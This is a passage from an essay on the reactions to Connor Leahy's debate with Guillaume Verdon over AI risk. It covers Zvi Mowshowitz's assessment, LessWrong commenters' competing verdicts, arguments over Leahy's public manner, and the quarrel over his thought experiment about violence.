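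The scheme lets an opponent who wants to be fair credit a good argument without forgiving a nasty post. Its weakness is that most people are ruder online than in person, and Mowshowitz didn't divide Leahy in the same way, although others objected to Leahy's public manner too. Mowshowitz admitted that he couldn't know which Verdon was the real one. That hardly matters for judging the arguments, since the first character is the one worth answering. The third matters most for judging the movement, because followers see his posts every day.

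Mowshowitz found that he, Verdon and Leahy had remarkably similar models of how the world works, a similarity Leahy had also noted. Their few differences changed the most important decisions. For example, two people might each accept a 5% risk of catastrophe in return for what AGI could bring. If one estimates the risk at 3% and the other at 8%, they can reach opposite conclusions while agreeing about nearly everything else.

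Before the debate, Yudkowsky doubted that he and Verdon had any factual disagreements to debate. Mowshowitz thought afterward that there were factual disagreements and that they would be worth exploring. He said people could write many books about the questions the debate raised.

He was glad to have studied one debate with Verdon this closely but saw no need to do it again. In his newsletter a few days later, he told readers not to miss Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the economist Tyler Cowen but said they "may or may not wish to miss" Verdon's debate with Leahy.

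### Two listeners and one recording

The LessWrong listener whose notes record much of the debate was far more critical. The listener thought AI might one day threaten humanity but was nowhere near doing so yet, and had hoped to hear solid, preferably new arguments against developing it at full speed. Instead, the listener heard tribal posturing by two people talking past each other, judged both performances poor, and called Leahy's behaviour "seriously embarrassing to the AI safety movement".

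The listener suspected that Verdon had come in good faith but without a plan, and so struggled to steer the conversation. They thought Leahy wanted an easy win and wanted to show that Verdon was evil and a hypocrite. These are guesses about motives, and Leahy described a better motive when he explained his conditional questions. The listener's report of how the debate affected them is stronger evidence. Their opinion on the danger of AI didn't change, but they became more sceptical of people who treat Leahy as an authority on it. The listener's views fell between the two camps, so they were the kind of person a debate might persuade, and this one somewhat lowered Leahy's standing with them.

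The listener wrote notes while watching and had already called the debate "insufferable" after an hour, before the chapter on AI began. They may have been too irritated to judge the next hour fairly.

The first long reply came from a commenter who shared Leahy's view that AI development should already have slowed or stopped. The commenter had also watched the whole recording and thought Leahy was right about everything he said. In their view, Verdon made a few interesting points but was mostly incoherent or evasive. They thought Leahy spent hours trying to find the real disagreement while Verdon kept him from it, and that the moderator should have stepped in. The commenter acknowledged that Leahy might have challenged the evasions more skilfully, but doubted that they could have done better themselves. They also thought Leahy was better at live debates than Yudkowsky, though they granted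 that readers might not consider this a high bar.

They also conceded that they might be biased because they already knew Leahy's arguments. This probably explains much of the gap between the two verdicts. The psychologist Elizabeth Newton showed a similar effect in 1990, when she asked people to tap out the rhythms of well-known songs on a table. The tappers, who could hear the tune in their heads, expected listeners to recognise about half of the songs, but the listeners, who heard only the taps, recognised 3 out of 120.

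The commenter recognized Leahy's underlying argument and the listener didn't, so the commenter's verdict is a better guide to whether Leahy was consistent. The listener's verdict is better evidence of whether newcomers could follow him. Leahy needed them to, because he was speaking on a popular podcast.

The listener said much the same in reply. They complained mainly that Leahy's performance would convince nobody outside LessWrong, where people would agree with him anyway, rather than that he was wrong. They thought he should have established early on that both men wanted life to flourish and spread, then explained why he considered the risk high and let Verdon explain why he considered it low, continuing until one of them gave a reason the other rejected.

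### Whether Verdon won the audience

Another commenter on the safety side thought Verdon had won, despite finding his arguments bad and entirely unpersuasive. The commenter saw the debate as a social and emotional contest as much as an intellectual one, and thought Leahy needed to show viewers why Verdon was a poor person to side with, but didn't. The commenter considered Verdon very good at preventing that kind of conversation and doubted he would have accepted the debate if he hadn't expected to win. They were frustrated that others on the forum couldn't see how lopsided it had been.

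Another suggestion in the thread was that when Leahy accused Verdon of confusing "is" with "ought", he should have immediately explained the mistake for viewers, even if Verdon was about to abandon the point. This seems right, because the terms alone don't explain the mistake to viewers unfamiliar with Hume, and the listener took the accusation for a display of fancy vocabulary.

Leahy's defender asked for evidence that Leahy had lost the audience, and refused to count comments from Verdon's fans on YouTube or X. The critic was worried about skilled technical people at the edge of Verdon's following, not neutral viewers, because they might build whatever the movement encouraged. The defender thought these people already liked Verdon and would be hard to win back, though neither commentator had any figures. The defender suggested that the safety side might do better to put its effort elsewhere.

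Figures wouldn't have settled the dispute either, unless the two had first agreed on what winning meant. If 600 of 1,000 viewers agreed with Verdon before the debate and 550 did afterward, Verdon would still have the majority, but Leahy would have gained 50 people. If those 50 were casual viewers and a handful of talented engineers moved the other way, the critic would still count the debate as a loss for Leahy.

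The critic wanted Verdon to face an experienced professor and named Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning who now works on AI safety. Bengio's record suggests that experience may not be enough. At the Munk Debates in Toronto in June 2023, he and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research posed an existential threat, against Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. About two thirds of the audience agreed with Bengio's side beforehand and slightly fewer did afterwards, so LeCun and Mitchell won under the event's rules, which give victory to the side that gains support. However, neither of them behaved much like Verdon on Twitter.

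Another commenter in the thread thought Verdon didn't deserve an opponent like Bengio. Commenters then discussed a debate, perhaps in writing, between Bengio and Alex Turner, a safety researcher who has criticised some of the standard arguments for AI catastrophe. This would probably teach more people who already follow the subject, but it wouldn't reach Verdon's followers, who were the reason for proposing a new debater. The critic also suggested that Leahy practise against friends who could imitate Verdon's style, but doubted he would take the advice.

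Some readers objected to the format. One said debates were a poor way to find the truth, so it was no surprise that this one was insufferable. Another thought people trying to form an opinion should read what both sides had written, and that debating to persuade others made the public argument more hostile. Verdon's writing does explain his physics more fully than the debate did. But it contains slogans with few exceptions to them, and he said that some technologies might deserve a ban only when a live opponent pressed him. The debate therefore produced something useful, but it took a lot of viewers' time.

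### Leahy's public manner

Comments on Mowshowitz's post were less about who had won than about whether Leahy was a good spokesman for AI safety. One commenter wasn't fond of what they called Leahy's culture-war persona. They said that fairly minor quirks in Yudkowsky's personality in the 2000s had left him with about a dozen people who still spend far too much time hating him, whereas Bostrom attracted little mockery. They argued that researchers at Oxford and the big effective altruist funders were friendly and thoughtful on purpose, because anyone serious about saving the world has an incentive to be likeable. If everything went well, people who enjoy a fight would look back on Leahy's manner with admiration, but the commenter doubted that it was helping.

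Another commenter drew a lesson from *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which a scientist who has found a comet heading for Earth loses her temper on a frivolous television show and is mocked. The commenter wanted only the calmest and most polished speakers to present such dangers, and thought safety advocates should leave Twitter. Someone correctly replied that a film can't be evidence of how the public behaves, since its writers decide what happens, and asked for real cases instead.

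The evidence on manner is thin, consisting of two famous names and a film. Leahy's critics mostly did not address one defence of his style, which is that Verdon avoided direct answers and someone who never raises his voice may never get one. Remarks that did nothing to get an answer, such as Leahy's comparison of libertarians to house cats, are harder to defend. The listener called that remark a signal to Leahy's own side, and even Leahy's defender agreed that it was a quip but insisted that its point was valid.

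A third commenter worried that the quarrel with e/acc was becoming a tribal conflict that would damage the judgement of people in AI safety, and possibly AI policy as well. They proposed that people correct bad arguments against their opponents as readily as bad arguments against themselves, and that prominent people do so most visibly. Some of the LessWrong discussion meets this standard. A commenter who thought Leahy had debated very poorly still defended his question about the vacuum, and Leahy's strongest defender criticised him for the remark that caused the most trouble afterwards.

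### Grandstanding, and an invitation to Yudkowsky

Both speakers were polite about the debate at first, but Verdon later said Leahy had been grandstanding. Mowshowitz, who reported this, accepted that some of Leahy's questions looked like attempts to trap Verdon, but saw a clear purpose behind them.

Verdon had a point when he complained that Leahy's tone was performative. A listener with no loyalty to e/acc had independently made the same complaint, and Leahy could expect people to suspect a performance after he demanded an answer several times and then said he was only probing an intuition. The complaint is weaker when applied to Leahy's questions, because performers usually avoid questions that bore the audience, and Leahy persisted with his opening question about bans.

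Verdon also invited Yudkowsky to debate him. Mowshowitz welcomed the invitation but did not assume a debate would follow, and none is known to have taken place.

Other people on the safety side still wanted to debate Verdon. Liron Shapira hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and thinks AI is extremely likely to doom humanity soon. Shapira (2025) released *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army*, a recording of a conversation on X from September 2023, five months before the debate with Leahy came out. It lasts almost four hours, and Verdon joins after more than an hour. Shapira called it the only time Verdon hadn't been "too chicken" to debate him.

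The taunt is unfair as a general description, because Verdon has debated Leahy and Buterin at length, but he had also turned down Patel and backed out of a debate with Hendrycks. Shapira's chapter headings suggest that the earlier conversation covered topics that Verdon and Leahy barely discussed. It opens with "foom", the idea that an AI could improve itself so fast that nobody would have time to react. Later chapters deal with how hard it would be to switch off an AI and how much slow hardware would limit it.

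### The quarrel over Leahy's example of violence

The worst of the aftermath concerned Leahy's example of why competition needs limits, in which two men in a studio use words instead of guns. According to Mowshowitz, Verdon noted at the time that the example was a mistake but showed no real alarm.

Verdon reacted quite differently online. According to Mowshowitz, he made several accusations in a post quoting AI Safety Memes, an X account that publicises warnings about AI. Mowshowitz checked one of them, that Leahy had called for violence, against the transcript. He said it came with the familiar charge that people worried about AI were future terrorists.

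Mowshowitz answered that Leahy had only described the ordinary basis of law and order, and had neither threatened Verdon nor encouraged anyone else to attack him. Mowshowitz thought Verdon's accusation was so plainly false that Verdon must have been either deliberately talking nonsense or suffering from an unhealthy paranoia he had shown no sign of in the debate.

Mowshowitz was right that Leahy's remark was not a threat. Someone making a threat says what will happen to the other person if they don't comply, whereas in Leahy's example both men have ruled out the shooting. Verdon's calm in the studio supports this reading, since he heard the remark in its full context and didn't treat it as a threat. He made a similar point in the conversation on X.

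Some people were ready to believe Verdon's accusation that Leahy had called for violence. In March 2023 Yudkowsky had written in *Time* magazine that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an international ban on large AI training runs. Many readers took this as a call for violence, but he said he meant lawful force by states under a treaty, not attacks by individuals. Verdon could have made the serious argument that a ban on some kinds of AI ultimately depends on police, and between countries perhaps on armies, so anyone who proposes one should say how much force they would accept. His accusation skips that argument, and it would apply equally to the laws that protect his company from theft.

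Leahy's strongest defender on LessWrong, who thought he was right about everything, still found the remark inappropriate. They called it the "headshot comment", which suggests that the wording was graphic, and said people could take the thought experiment for a veiled death threat against the other speaker. They didn't believe Leahy had meant it as a threat, and thought nobody could be perfect through three frustrating hours, but they still considered it rude. The listener, who was far more critical of Leahy, hadn't mentioned the remark.

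Mowshowitz also called it a tactical error, because Leahy hadn't needed the example and it gave Verdon an opening. Leahy could have made the same point about competition, without involving anyone present, by saying that fear of arrest keeps a shopkeeper from burning down a rival's shop.
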